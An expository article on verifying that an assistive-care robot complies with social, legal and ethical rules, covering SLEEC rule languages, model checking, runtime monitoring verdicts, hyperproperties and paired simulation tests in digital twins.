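# Using digital twins to verify that AI agents comply with norms

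## Norms, agents and digital twins

An AI agent is a robotic or software system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, with little human supervision. Self-driving cars and care robots are examples. People expect such agents to succeed at their tasks, but also to obey the law, respect privacy, and ask before interfering in somebody's life. Developers who want to show in advance that an agent will meet these expectations can prove properties of its design mathematically, test it in a laboratory, or run it in a simulation. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system, kept up to date by a stream of data from that system. To verify that an agent complies with norms, developers can run it inside the twin, record what happens, and check the record against written rules.

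Most published norms for AI are too general to check in this way. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, for example, includes human dignity and human oversight among its values and principles, but the maker of a care robot can't determine from it whether the robot may call an ambulance when the person on the floor objects. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposed a process for turning general norms into normative requirements, which are concrete, checkable demands on one agent. A SLEEC rule, named after the five adjectives in that title, is a normative requirement written in a small formal language of triggers, responses, deadlines and exceptions. The language is close enough to English for lawyers and ethicists to work with. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability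 Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) analysed 233 requirements written in it across nine case studies.

The process has five stages:

1. *Capability specification.* Developers list what the agent can perceive and do, since a capability may bring a norm into play (a camera raises questions of privacy) and a norm may call for a capability (a duty of care is empty if the robot cannot summon help).
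2. *Elicitation.* Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. *Well-formedness checking.* Software tools search the rules for conflicts, redundancies, gaps and excessive restrictions, and the people who wrote the rules repair them.
4. *Implementation.* Engineers build the rules into the agent's design, its training data and its guardrails, which are programs that watch the agent at work and constrain what it does.
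5. *Verification.* Engineers establish that the agent satisfies the rules, and only then deploy it.

A project that fails at any stage either returns to an earlier stage or ends. The authors consider it a good result to cancel a project that cannot meet its rules.

Digital twins appear in one sentence of the paper's list of open challenges, not in any of the five stages. The sentence follows a passage on why it is hard to build an agent that verifiably satisfies a set of rules. Someone has to trace abstract notions such as consent down to the machine's low-level actions, but consent may hold for days or weeks, while the machine senses and decides in cycles of a fraction of a second. Working out what a user intends can also take more computing power than a robot carries. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that high-fidelity simulation in a digital twin could ease these difficulties, but add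 that further research must first link such simulations formally to the rules. Without that link, a simulated run records the robot's behaviour but provides no evidence of whether it complies with a norm.

The simulation half of the idea has a precedent. *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics* (Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues, including Calinescu, 2021) describes a digital twin of a factory process in which a person and a robot arm work together on spot welding. The team turned to twins because Covid-19 restrictions limited their access to the physical facilities, and they built this one to test safety claims about the arm's controller. A simulator already calculates the positions, distances and speeds that such claims are mostly about, but it does not calculate terms like assent, which norms introduce.

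### The ALMI robot and its rules

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate their process with an assistive-care robot from the Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI) project. The robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. It is a TIAGo, a wheeled robot made by PAL Robotics. According to the University of Toronto, whose researchers keep a repository of normative requirements, it is 110 to 140 centimetres tall and has a camera on its head, software for understanding and producing speech, and one arm that can reach 87 centimetres and lift three kilograms.

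The project prototyped two tasks, developed with potential users and their carers at a large Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. In the first, the robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing ingredients and giving reminders of the steps. In the second, it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or there is a fire. The repository's entry, the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, lists four people who wrote SLEEC rules for the robot. Their fields are computer science, engineering, social and moral psychology, and moral psychology with law. It lists no users or carers.

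SLEEC rules have two kinds of term, events and measures. An event happens at an instant, while a measure is a value the robot can read when it needs to. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a small letter. A timer issues the event *MealTime*, the robot's perception reports *HumanOnFloor*, and the robot performs *InformUser* or *CallEmergencySupport*. The measure *userOccupied* is true while the user is busy with something the robot should not interrupt, *humanAssents* is true if the user agrees to a call for help, and *userResponsive* is true if the user reacts when spoken to. A rule has a trigger and a response, and may also have a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the normal response.

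| Rule | As published | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater | Tell the user about the meal within ten minutes, but put it off if the user is busy. |
| R2 | when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | If the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within two minutes, whatever else is going on. |
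| R3', base | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If the user is on the floor, call for help within four minutes. |
| R3', defeater | unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute | If the user is responsive and does not agree to the call, hold off for one minute. |

R3' revises the original R3, which conflicted with R2 and left an unconscious person without help. Under R3', the robot must make the call within four minutes if a fallen user agrees to it or does not respond. In the second case, *userResponsive* is false, so the defeater does not apply. If the user refuses, the rule forbids the call for one minute, after which it neither requires nor forbids one.

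Checking a rule requires a trace, the time-ordered record of what happened in one simulated or real run. Feng and colleagues define it as a finite sequence of states (E₁, M₁, δ₁), …, (Eₙ, Mₙ, δₙ), where Eᵢ is the set of events that occur at step i, Mᵢ gives the value of every measure, and δᵢ is the time. Calinescu and colleagues give an example in looser notation. At meal time, with the user free, the robot announces the meal and goes to fetch ingredients. The user then falls. The robot abandons its errand after three ticks of the clock, and after two more it confirms the user's assent and calls for help. Five ticks exceed the four minutes that the original R3 allows, so the trace violates the rule. It also violates R3', because the user assents and the defeater therefore does not apply. A verification tool found this trace without a simulator, by searching a model of a candidate design in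 which the engineers had inadvertently prioritised finishing the current task over responding to an emergency. A simulated run can produce a trace of the same form if someone translates the simulator's output into events and measures.

Systems engineers and people who build simulations use the word verification differently. In systems engineering, SEBoK is a standard reference work, and its entry *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Its companion entry, *Validation (glossary)*, defines validation as confirmation that the system suits its intended use. For simulations, *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines verification as establishing that a program correctly solves the equations of its model, and validation as establishing how accurately the model represents the real world for the purpose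 at hand. It is a chapter of a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. A team that tests ALMI in a twin therefore has to verify, in the engineers' sense, that the robot meets R1, R2 and R3', and to validate the twin, in the modellers' sense, by comparing it with a real flat with a real person in it.

Compliance and conformance are easy to confuse. Compliance means that behaviour satisfies a rule. Conformance is a measure of how closely the twin's traces match those of the real system. A robot that complies perfectly in a twin with poor conformance is a concern because it may still break the rule in the real system.

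### Models, shadows and twins

The term "digital twin" originated at NASA around 2010, when the agency wanted simulations that would follow the life of an individual vehicle using its sensor readings and service history. People now also apply the term to factories, cities, patients and ice sheets, and its meaning has become less precise. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the manufacturing literature by how closely the digital object was integrated with the physical one, and found little work on full twins.

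Their distinction between model, shadow and twin is now the usual one, and *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) defines it by automated data flow. A digital model, like a design drawing of a car, exchanges no data automatically with the real system. A digital shadow, like the speed and mileage on a car's digital dashboard, receives data automatically from the real system. A digital twin also sends data back automatically, so that a change in the digital object changes the real one. In ALMI's case, a simulated flat that an engineer drew once from a floor plan would be a model. If it updated automatically from the robot's own records of where things are, it would be a shadow, and if its results also adjusted the robot's guardrails without human help, it would be a twin.

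Few people follow this strictly. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) proposes only a shadow, because security concerns make it very unlikely that the digital side could ever control the real system, but it still uses the word "twin". Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, require the control loop. The National Academies also regard two-way interaction as essential, but they allow either direction to go through a person. Under their definition, an engineer who reads the simulated results and then corrects the robot, or keeps it out of the flat, completes the loop.

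The broader usage of "digital twin" is the sensible one for checking norms. Data must flow from the real home to the simulated one so that the simulation represents that particular home. An automatic flow in the other direction can even interfere with the test, because the twin would be changing the robot being tested.

Because a digital twin is tied to data from the real system, it can test how ALMI behaves for a particular user, in their home as it is this week. An ordinary simulator can test ALMI in a thousand invented flats, and is probably the better tool for finding out how the robot behaves in flats generally. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, an account of recent ALMI work, points out that furniture gets rearranged and that objects turn up in unexpected places. Suppose that a relative has moved the sofa, and the robot can no longer see the patch of floor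 behind it. A simulation of the flat as it was in spring would show prompt emergency calls under R3', while one that followed the robot's current map might show late ones. ALMI already collects some of the necessary data, because its map of the user's surroundings records the positions of household objects. Douthwaite and colleagues mention that a twin also preserves the history of the individual system, so engineers can investigate unexpected behaviour after it occurs. If the robot once called for help too late, they could rerun that evening with a corrected version.

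The data link between a twin and its physical system does not supply the rules or settle what their terms mean. A microphone in the flat may pick up a groan, but somebody has to decide whether the groan counts as refusal, assent or no response, and build that decision in. The data also don't cover what has not happened yet. If a user has never fallen, there are no data on how she would answer a robot from the floor, and R3' depends on that answer. The summary of the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) says that methods for validating predictions well beyond the available data still need research. It also says that validation must continue for as long as the physical system, its sensors and the twin keep changing, and it reports a view from several of the committee's hearings that publicity around twins currently outweighs the evidence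 of success.

ALMI is no exception so far. Stefanakos reports experiments, in simulation and with a real TIAGo in a home-like setting, that tested whether the robot could plan safe routes around a moving person. They provide useful evidence about collisions but not about R1, R2 or R3'.

### From the norm to the real robot

Suppose ALMI's makers did have a twin of one user's flat, and wanted to conclude from it that the robot will respect her wishes after she falls. They would need a chain of six items, each following from the one before.

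1. *The norm.* Those who care for a person should respect her autonomy, including her refusal of help.
2. *The rule.* R3' stands in for the norm. Spoken assent is a proxy for autonomy and one minute is somebody's judgement of how long a refusal should hold, so a robot could satisfy the rule and still fail the norm.
3. *The trace mapping.* A function turns what the simulator records, such as body positions and sounds, into *HumanOnFloor*, *humanAssents* and the rest. If it registers a fall when the simulated body touches the floor, while the real robot registers one only when its camera recognises a person lying there, the four minutes start at different moments.
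4. *The verdict on one run.* A monitor, which is a program that reads a trace, reports that the rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. An unconscious user, no call, and a recording that stops two minutes after the fall make an undecided case. Once rule and trace are fixed, this is the one item on the list that is pure calculation.
5. *The claim about many runs.* From a large number of verdicts the makers estimate how often the robot breaks the rule. The estimate holds for the mix of situations that they chose to simulate, and a thousand quiet evenings without a fall add nothing to it as far as R3' is concerned.
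6. *The claim about the real system.* The makers infer that the robot in the flat will break the rule about as seldom as the robot in the twin. That depends on conformance between the two, and in particular on the features that the rule turns on. If the real user takes three minutes to answer a question that the simulated user answered in ten seconds, a robot that never missed the deadline in the twin may well miss it in her kitchen.

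## Writing the norm as a rule and checking the design first

ALMI's rule about falls began as the principle of respect for autonomy. A robot can't observe autonomy, so the stakeholders used the user's assent as a proxy. They matched the proxy to a capability, the speech recognition behind *humanAssents*, and wrote a rule about when the robot must consult *humanAssents*. To call for help after a fall, the robot only needed to detect the fall and place the call. According to Calinescu and colleagues, the idea of adding *humanAssents* came from the ethical frameworks.

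### The rule language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define the SLEEC language in full. A specification begins by declaring the events and measures. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a point on an ordered scale (light, moderate or strong wind, for example). The rules follow, in this general form:

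> when *event* and *guard* then *response* within *time limit* unless *condition* then *other response*

Only the event and the response are required. The guard is a condition on measures that must hold for the rule to apply. A writer can also add "otherwise" and a fallback response, in case the robot misses the time limit. A rule can forbid an event only for a stated time, since an open-ended prohibition would disable the capability permanently. Five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering tried the language, and this restriction was the main one that made them rewrite their rules. They also had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with a number. I think this is a merit of the language, because somebody has to choose the number eventually.

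Defeaters can be stacked, and the last one whose condition holds decides the outcome. One of the paper's examples is a rule for a firefighting drone: when *CameraStart* then *SoundAlarm*, unless *personNearby* then *GoHome*, unless *temperature* > 35. With a person nearby and a temperature of 20 degrees, the drone must go home rather than sound a loud alarm next to them. At 36 degrees there is probably a fire. The last defeater has no response attached, so the rule requires nothing and the drone may go on filming.

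The word "unless" needs care. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that should open the curtains unless the user is undressed. Most people will infer that it should leave them closed if she is undressed. But a speaker can add "and if she is undressed, it depends on how distressed she is" without contradicting themselves, so the inference is not part of the sentence's meaning. They therefore read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ", and define the longer form, "φ unless ψ, in which case χ", as (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that "unless", read this way, amounts to an inclusive "or" and leads to inconsistencies once a rule has several exceptions. The SLEEC tools avoid the problem by testing the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the last.

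### What a rule means

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate rules into tock-CSP so that a machine can check them. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a mathematical notation that describes a system by the events it can take part in and the orders in which they can occur. tock-CSP adds an event called *tock*, which marks the passing of one unit of time. The three timed responses translate as follows, where *Skip* means the process ends.

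| Response in the rule | tock-CSP process | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| e within t | t ◀ (e → Skip) | At most t tocks may pass before e happens. |
| e within t otherwise r | (e → Skip) ▵ₜ r | If e has not happened after t tocks, the response r takes over. |
| not e within t | Wait(t) | Time passes for t tocks, without e, and then the process ends. |

A whole rule is a loop that waits for its trigger, reads the measures it needs before the next tock, runs the process for the response that applies, and then waits again. A tock represents one second in the published tool and one minute in the ALMI example.

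This translation explains why R3' requires nothing once its one-minute prohibition ends. If the user is responsive and refuses help, the rule becomes Wait(1), and after one tock the loop returns to waiting for the next *HumanOnFloor*. The four-minute duty to call does not return because the defeater replaced it. Suppose a woman falls, says "no, leave me", and loses consciousness two minutes later. R3' then requires nothing of the robot unless its perception system reports *HumanOnFloor* again. The robot could leave her there and still comply if it reports each fall only once, but it would soon have to call if it reports the fall every few seconds. I doubt the people who wrote the rule meant her safety to depend on this. They could fix the rule by adding another event, such as a timer that makes the robot ask again. In the University of Toronto's fuller rule set for ALMI, the stakeholders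 made a correction of this kind, adding an event called *AskCallHelp* to resolve a conflict.

The start of the rule has a similar difficulty. Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that a measure's value is always available immediately, so the value at the moment of the fall determines which of the two branches of R3' applies. The robot cannot have asked the user anything by then. Somebody has to decide what value *humanAssents* takes before she answers, and that value can determine whether the robot must call or must not call.

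LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, uses first-order logic instead. Each kind of event becomes a class of objects, and each measure becomes an attribute that has a value at each moment. In outline, R2 then reads:

∀a : SmokeDetectorAlarm · ∃c : CallEmergencySupport · a.time ≤ c.time ≤ a.time + 2

A satisfiability checker looks for a finite set of objects that makes all the formulas true together. If it finds one, that set is a trace that obeys the rules. If none exists, the checker produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible.

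Both translations can expose conflicts and redundant rules. SLEEC-TK, the toolkit based on tock-CSP, compares rules in pairs, while LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set at once. Feng and colleagues also check whether the rules suit the robot's purpose. L(Rules) is the set of traces that obey every rule, and L(p) is the set of traces that contain some behaviour p. If the robot ought to be able to do p and L(Rules) ∩ L(p) is empty, the rules are too restrictive. If the robot ought never to do p and the intersection is not empty, the rules are insufficient. Their tool found 62 problems in the 233 rules they analysed. However, it can only test behaviours that somebody thought to write down, and Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a formal criterion for when a set of rules is complete.

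### The two faults in ALMI's first rules

The original R3 required the robot to call for help within four minutes of a fall, but prohibited the call if the user did not assent. Calinescu and colleagues list this prohibition as lasting four minutes in their table of rules, but in their text they describe the repair as shortening it from three minutes to one.

The difference affects both of the faults they found. The first is the conflict between R3 and R2. Suppose the user falls at time 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds s minutes later. R2 requires a call by s + 2. If R3 forbids calls until minute 4, the robot cannot obey both rules when the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. If the prohibition ends at minute 3, the rules conflict only when the alarm sounds less than one minute after the fall. In the text, the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three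 minutes of the fall, which fits neither version. For instance, if the alarm sounds at two and a half minutes, R2 allows the robot until four and a half minutes to call, and the prohibition ends before then in both versions.

The one-minute prohibition in R3' removes the conflict when the fall comes first, because R2 then leaves at least two minutes to call. The conflict can still occur when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds, the robot has not called after 90 seconds, and the user then falls and refuses help. R2 now requires a call within 30 seconds, but R3' forbids one for 60. Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict, in which nobody has broken a rule yet but whatever happens next will break at least one. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid the conflict, although R2 doesn't require it to call that quickly.

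The other fault arose because an unconscious person can't assent, so R3's prohibition applied to her. LEGOS-SLEEC can reveal this fault if the stakeholders specify that the robot must be able to call within four minutes for a fallen user who has not assented. The check finds the fault if the prohibition lasts four minutes, because no trace that obeys R3 then contains such a call. It would miss the fault if the prohibition lasted only three, because the robot could call in the fourth minute. Adding *userResponsive* to the defeater repaired the rule, but the robot now also has to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user reacts.

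A corrected rule can still be implemented without the correction. The guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues describe for R3' blocks the emergency call unless *humanAssents* holds or a more urgent trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. Giving smoke priority would resolve the remaining conflict with R2, but the text of R3' doesn't include that priority. The description also omits *userResponsive*, so an engineer who followed it literally would again build a robot that ignores an unconscious user.

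Lawyers and ethicists have to understand such faults before they can correct them, but the SLEEC-TK checks output only a list of events and tocks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain this output and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts each fixed two of four faulty rules in 25 minutes without the model, and all four with it. Each group worked on a different robot the second time, so the study is only weak evidence that the explanations help.

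### Checking a design without simulating it

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a design against them before any robot or simulator exists. They model the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language of states, transitions and time limits, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. The model checker FDR then explores every state that the design can reach. The design complies with a rule if each of its traces, ignoring events that the rule does not mention, matches a trace that the rule allows, including the values of the measures. If FDR finds a trace that fails this test, it prints the trace as a counterexample.

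The late emergency call in ALMI's faulty design is a counterexample of this kind. In full, the trace runs:

| Minutes since the fall | Trace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | MealTime, userOccupied.false, InformUser, tock, FetchingIngredients | The user is free, so the robot announces the meal and fetches ingredients a minute later. |
| 0 | HumanOnFloor | The user falls, and R3's four minutes begin. |
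| 3 | tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients | The robot gives up its errand. |
| 5 | tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport | The user assents, and the robot calls. |

Three of the five minutes pass before the robot abandons its errand, so an engineer can see that making it abandon errands sooner may be enough.

The verdict depends on when the user assented. The trace records her assent only at minute five, although the rule is supposed to use its value at the time of the fall. If *humanAssents* was false when she fell, R3 forbade a call for four minutes and then required nothing, and a call at minute five broke no rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues let a design read its measures in any order during these checks, which may be why the tool accepted the late reading and reported a violation.

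They also checked a robot that helps people to dress, and found a fault that is much harder to see in the diagrams. Under one rule, if the robot abandons dressing, it must give the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before calling for support. The design used a single routine for all support calls, and an engineer, thinking of falls, had given that routine one minute to complete the call. If the user fell and the robot then abandoned dressing, the routine had to complete the call within one minute, but the rule forbade the call for two minutes. The experts decided that the one-minute limit was too strict and relaxed it.

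### Whether to simulate as well

When FDR finds no counterexample, it has proved that every behaviour of the model obeys the rule, including coincidences that no tester would think of. This is the strongest result in the process, but it applies only to a model of the control software's design. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial on the whole method, also ends with the verification of software design models.

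Such a model leaves out much of what could go wrong in the flat. *HumanOnFloor* arrives as an event. If the real camera can't see the user behind the sofa, the event never occurs and the rule never applies, so the software complies while she lies there. *humanAssents* is either true or false, but the real robot has to work it out from a mumbled answer, using a speech recogniser trained on other people's voices. An engineer typed in the time the robot needs to put down a saucepan and cross the kitchen. The model also allows the user to give any answer at any moment, but it contains nothing about how a frightened person on the floor is likely to behave. A simulation can include a camera, a floor plan, the trained software itself and some model of a person, which is the reason to run one.

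The exhaustive method has practical limits too. A model checker needs finite models, so the engineers must restrict a temperature to, say, whole numbers from 0 to 35. The number of states can also grow beyond what the computer can handle. On a large server, checking the drone took 14 seconds and checking the dressing robot took 863, but these were small models. The team could check only two of the drone's nine consistent rules and five of the dressing robot's sixteen, because experts had written rules about capabilities they imagined for future versions.

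Still, an exhaustive check of a simple model is arguably worth more than a sample of runs from a detailed one. The fault in the dressing robot appears only when a fall and an abandoned dressing coincide. If that happened on one simulated day in 10,000, a team that simulated 1,000 days would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. FDR finds it because it tries every order of events, however unlikely. A simple model can also require fewer assumptions about people. It lets the user refuse, agree or stay silent whenever the question arises, whereas a simulated user does only what her programmer specified. Without data on how the real user would respond, the simulator's extra detail may be invented.

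This argument holds only if the model covers everything the real robot does, and it leaves out missed falls and misheard answers. I would therefore check the design first, because that costs little and building a twin of a design with a known fault wastes money. I would then use the simulator mainly to test the proof's assumptions. If the proof assumes that ALMI can abandon any errand within a minute, I would simulate the user falling while ALMI is carrying a full pan, and measure how long ALMI takes to abandon the errand.

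## Which norms a simulated run can settle

A single simulation in which the user falls can show that the ALMI robot takes too long to put down a pan. But however many days are simulated, the runs cannot show that it will never film the user undressed, because the real robot will keep operating for longer than any run. A more detailed simulator would have the same limit.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard account of the difference in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that halts repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. A simulated run shows only the beginning of one execution, so it settles whether the program has a property only if neither the rest of that execution nor a different execution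 could change the answer.

### Prohibitions, deadlines and open-ended duties

Suppose ALMI must never record video while the user is undressed. If a run contains one second of such video, ALMI has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can repair that. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of property a safety property. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a point i such that

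σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ is the part of σ up to that point. In other words, every violation happens at an identifiable moment and is irremediable. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve physical harm. Serving customers in the order they arrive is also a safety property.

A run without a violation proves much less, because ALMI might still film the user a minute after the simulation stops, or in another run where the bathroom door is open. Runs can therefore show that an agent violates an unlimited prohibition, but not that it always complies. An exhaustive check like FDR's can prove compliance, but only for a model of the design.

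A single duty without a deadline has the opposite problem, because a run can show that the robot fulfilled it but never that the robot violated it. If the user is busy at mealtime, R1 requires ALMI to issue *RemindLater*, but it does not require the postponed reminder ever to come. Suppose the stakeholders add a rule that it must come eventually. A recording that ends at midnight, with no reminder given and the user still unfed, doesn't violate this rule, because ALMI could remind her at one in the morning. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property. Every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P, so it is never too late to comply. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) state in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* that a finite beginning can falsify a safety property but never a liveness property.

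A deadline removes the difficulty. When the smoke alarm sounds, R2 gives ALMI two minutes to call for help. ALMI complies if it calls after 90 seconds, and violates R2 if two minutes pass without a call. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that a duty to respond soon has many characteristics of a safety property because time keeps moving. The simulated clock must keep moving too. If the simulator freezes after one minute, before any call, R2 remains undecided. The prohibition in R3' also has a time limit, so a recording that covers the minute after a refusal settles whether it was violated.

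Such a run settles only whether ALMI met its duty for one alarm. R2 applies to every alarm, and ALMI may still miss the next one. Adding a deadline can also change the norm. If the stakeholders require the postponed reminder within two hours, a robot that gives it a minute late breaks the rule, though the user may not mind. Without a deadline, the rule may be closer to what the stakeholders meant, but no test can show that a robot has broken it.

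Many norms combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, suppose ALMI must stay with a fallen user until a carer arrives. The safety part is that ALMI does not leave before then. The liveness part is that a carer eventually arrives, though that is hardly ALMI's responsibility. A simulation can show ALMI leaving early, but it can't show that a carer will never arrive.

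### Verdicts on unfinished runs

A monitor has to return some verdict when a recording stops early. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, set two requirements. Impartiality means not returning "true" or "false" while some continuation could still overturn the answer. Anticipation means returning the answer as soon as no continuation could change it. A monitor with only two verdicts can't be impartial, so they use a third, "inconclusive", for a run that could still go either way. Their *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* applies the same three verdicts to properties with time limits.

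For some rules the verdict never changes. Bauer and colleagues' example is that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, which they write as

G(r → F a),

where G means "always" and F means "now or at some later time". If r is a postponement and a is a reminder, this is the rule about ALMI's postponed reminders. An outstanding reminder may still come, and if all the reminders so far have come, a future one may not. The three-valued monitor returns "inconclusive" after every finite run.

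They split "inconclusive" in two to make the monitor more informative. The verdict is "presumably true" if the run would satisfy the rule if it ended there, and "presumably false" otherwise. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) objects that this treats an unfinished run as a complete one, which can produce arbitrary answers. Suppose one robot gives every postponed reminder within ten minutes and another takes six hours. If the first recording stops just after a postponement and the second just after a reminder, the faster robot gets "presumably false" and the slower one gets "presumably true". Reporting how long each user waited would be more useful.

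Sometimes a run does have a natural end. If the stakeholders agree that a meal reminder is worthless after bedtime, they have effectively set a deadline. A run that lasts until bedtime is then complete, and two verdicts are enough.

Verdicts need more care for contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only when the robot has broken another duty. Suppose ALMI must call emergency support within four minutes of a fall and, if it fails to, must alert a neighbour within the next minute. If the stakeholders write this as a single SLEEC rule with an "otherwise" clause, the monitor reports that a robot that misses the call but alerts the neighbour has complied, even though the user waited up to five minutes for help.

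If the makers write two rules instead, a monitor that checks both together returns a permanent verdict of "violated" at minute four, whether or not the robot then alerts the neighbour. The makers need a separate verdict for each duty. They also need runs in which the robot fails the first duty, because a robot that always calls on time never has to alert anybody. In a simulator they can cut the phone line for four minutes, which would be dangerous with a real person on the floor. Software that checks rules for conflicts can also miss these cases if it searches only for traces that obey every rule, because the robot calls on time in all of them and the duty to alert the neighbour never arises.

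### Permissions

A robot can comply with a permission without ever using it. R3', for example, permits a call once a minute has passed since a refusal, so a monitor has nothing to check. Other permissions require that something remain possible, such as the user being able to send ALMI out of the room whenever she likes. A week in which she never does so is no evidence that she could. One run in which she tells it to leave and it goes shows that this is possible in that situation, but no single run can show that it is impossible.

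The original R3 violated a requirement of this kind because it left no way to make a call when the user was unconscious. To prove this, Calinescu and colleagues needed a tool that analyses all the traces the rules allow. A thousand simulated falls without a call would be evidence of the violation but would not prove it.

A simulator can at least test a permission at moments when the user doesn't use it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for agents in simulated military missions. The software applies each proposed action to a copy of the simulated world, checks the result, and carries out the action only if the rules permit it. A tester could likewise copy the state of ALMI's flat every ten minutes and have the user say "please leave" in each copy. If the stakeholders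 decide that ALMI must then leave within 30 seconds, a single run can show that ALMI breaks this new rule. But the rule is stricter than the permission, which might only require that the user has some way of sending ALMI out.

### Norms that compare runs

Some norms concern how runs differ, so a monitor can't check them one run at a time. Suppose a neighbour is visiting when the user's medicine is due. In one run, the medicine is for a condition the user keeps private, and ALMI asks the neighbour to leave. In another, it is a vitamin, and ALMI lets him stay. ALMI never names the medicine aloud, and neither run looks improper on its own, but comparing them shows that a neighbour who knows ALMI's habits can infer something about the user's health.

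A hyperproperty is a requirement on how the runs of one system relate to each other. Confidentiality, for example, requires that any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an outsider. Formally, an ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025). *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presents monitors for hyperproperties that can read several runs side by side or one after another, which standard monitors for single traces can't do.

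A tester can refute such a rule by finding one pair of runs that breaks it, but can't prove it by finding pairs that comply, however many there are. Even refutation may be impossible when a rule requires a matching run to exist, because a match the tester hasn't found may still turn up. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) defines an observation as a finite set of finite traces, and notes that for some properties no observation can lead to a conclusive verdict. An example is the rule that for every run with the private medicine, some run with a vitamin must look the same to the neighbour.

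#### A paired test for accent

Equal treatment is a norm of this kind, and it is where a simulator has its clearest advantage over the field. Suppose the makers want to know whether ALMI responds equally well to users with different accents. They start two runs from the same state, with the same flat, the same fall, the same errand in progress and the same random numbers for sensor noise. The user says the same words at the same volume in both runs, and only her accent changes. The results might look like this, in minutes and seconds:

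| Event | Accent A | Accent B |
|---|---|---|
| User falls | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| ALMI asks whether to call for help | 0:55 | 0:55 |
| User first says "yes, please call" | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| ALMI registers her assent | 1:02 | 3:30, after repeating the question twice |
| ALMI calls emergency support | 1:10 | 3:38 |

Each run complies with R3', since ALMI calls after the first minute and before the fourth is over. But the user with accent B waits almost two and a half minutes longer. Suppose the stakeholders decide that accent may change the time of the call by at most 30 seconds. The rule is then

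|t(π) − t(π′)| ≤ 30 seconds

for every two runs π and π′ that differ only in the user's accent, where t is the time of the call. This pair violates it.

If the robot's own software makes random choices, a single pair may differ by chance, so the makers could run 20 pairs with different falls and errands. Suppose the waits differ by more than 30 seconds in ten pairs, and accent B has the longer wait in nine of those. If accent made no difference, each accent would be equally likely to have the longer wait, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 2 percent of the time.

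Nobody can repeat a real fall with only the speaker's accent changed. Real speakers with different accents also differ in age, health, vocabulary and the noise in their homes, so in the field one can usually compare only groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that observe a long sequence of decisions and estimate, with error bounds, how unequal they are. They cover measures such as demographic parity, under which different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. But if speakers with accent B tend to live in noisier flats, their rate may be lower even if accent itself has no effect. A paired test, which changes only the accent, can separate the effect of accent from that of noise.

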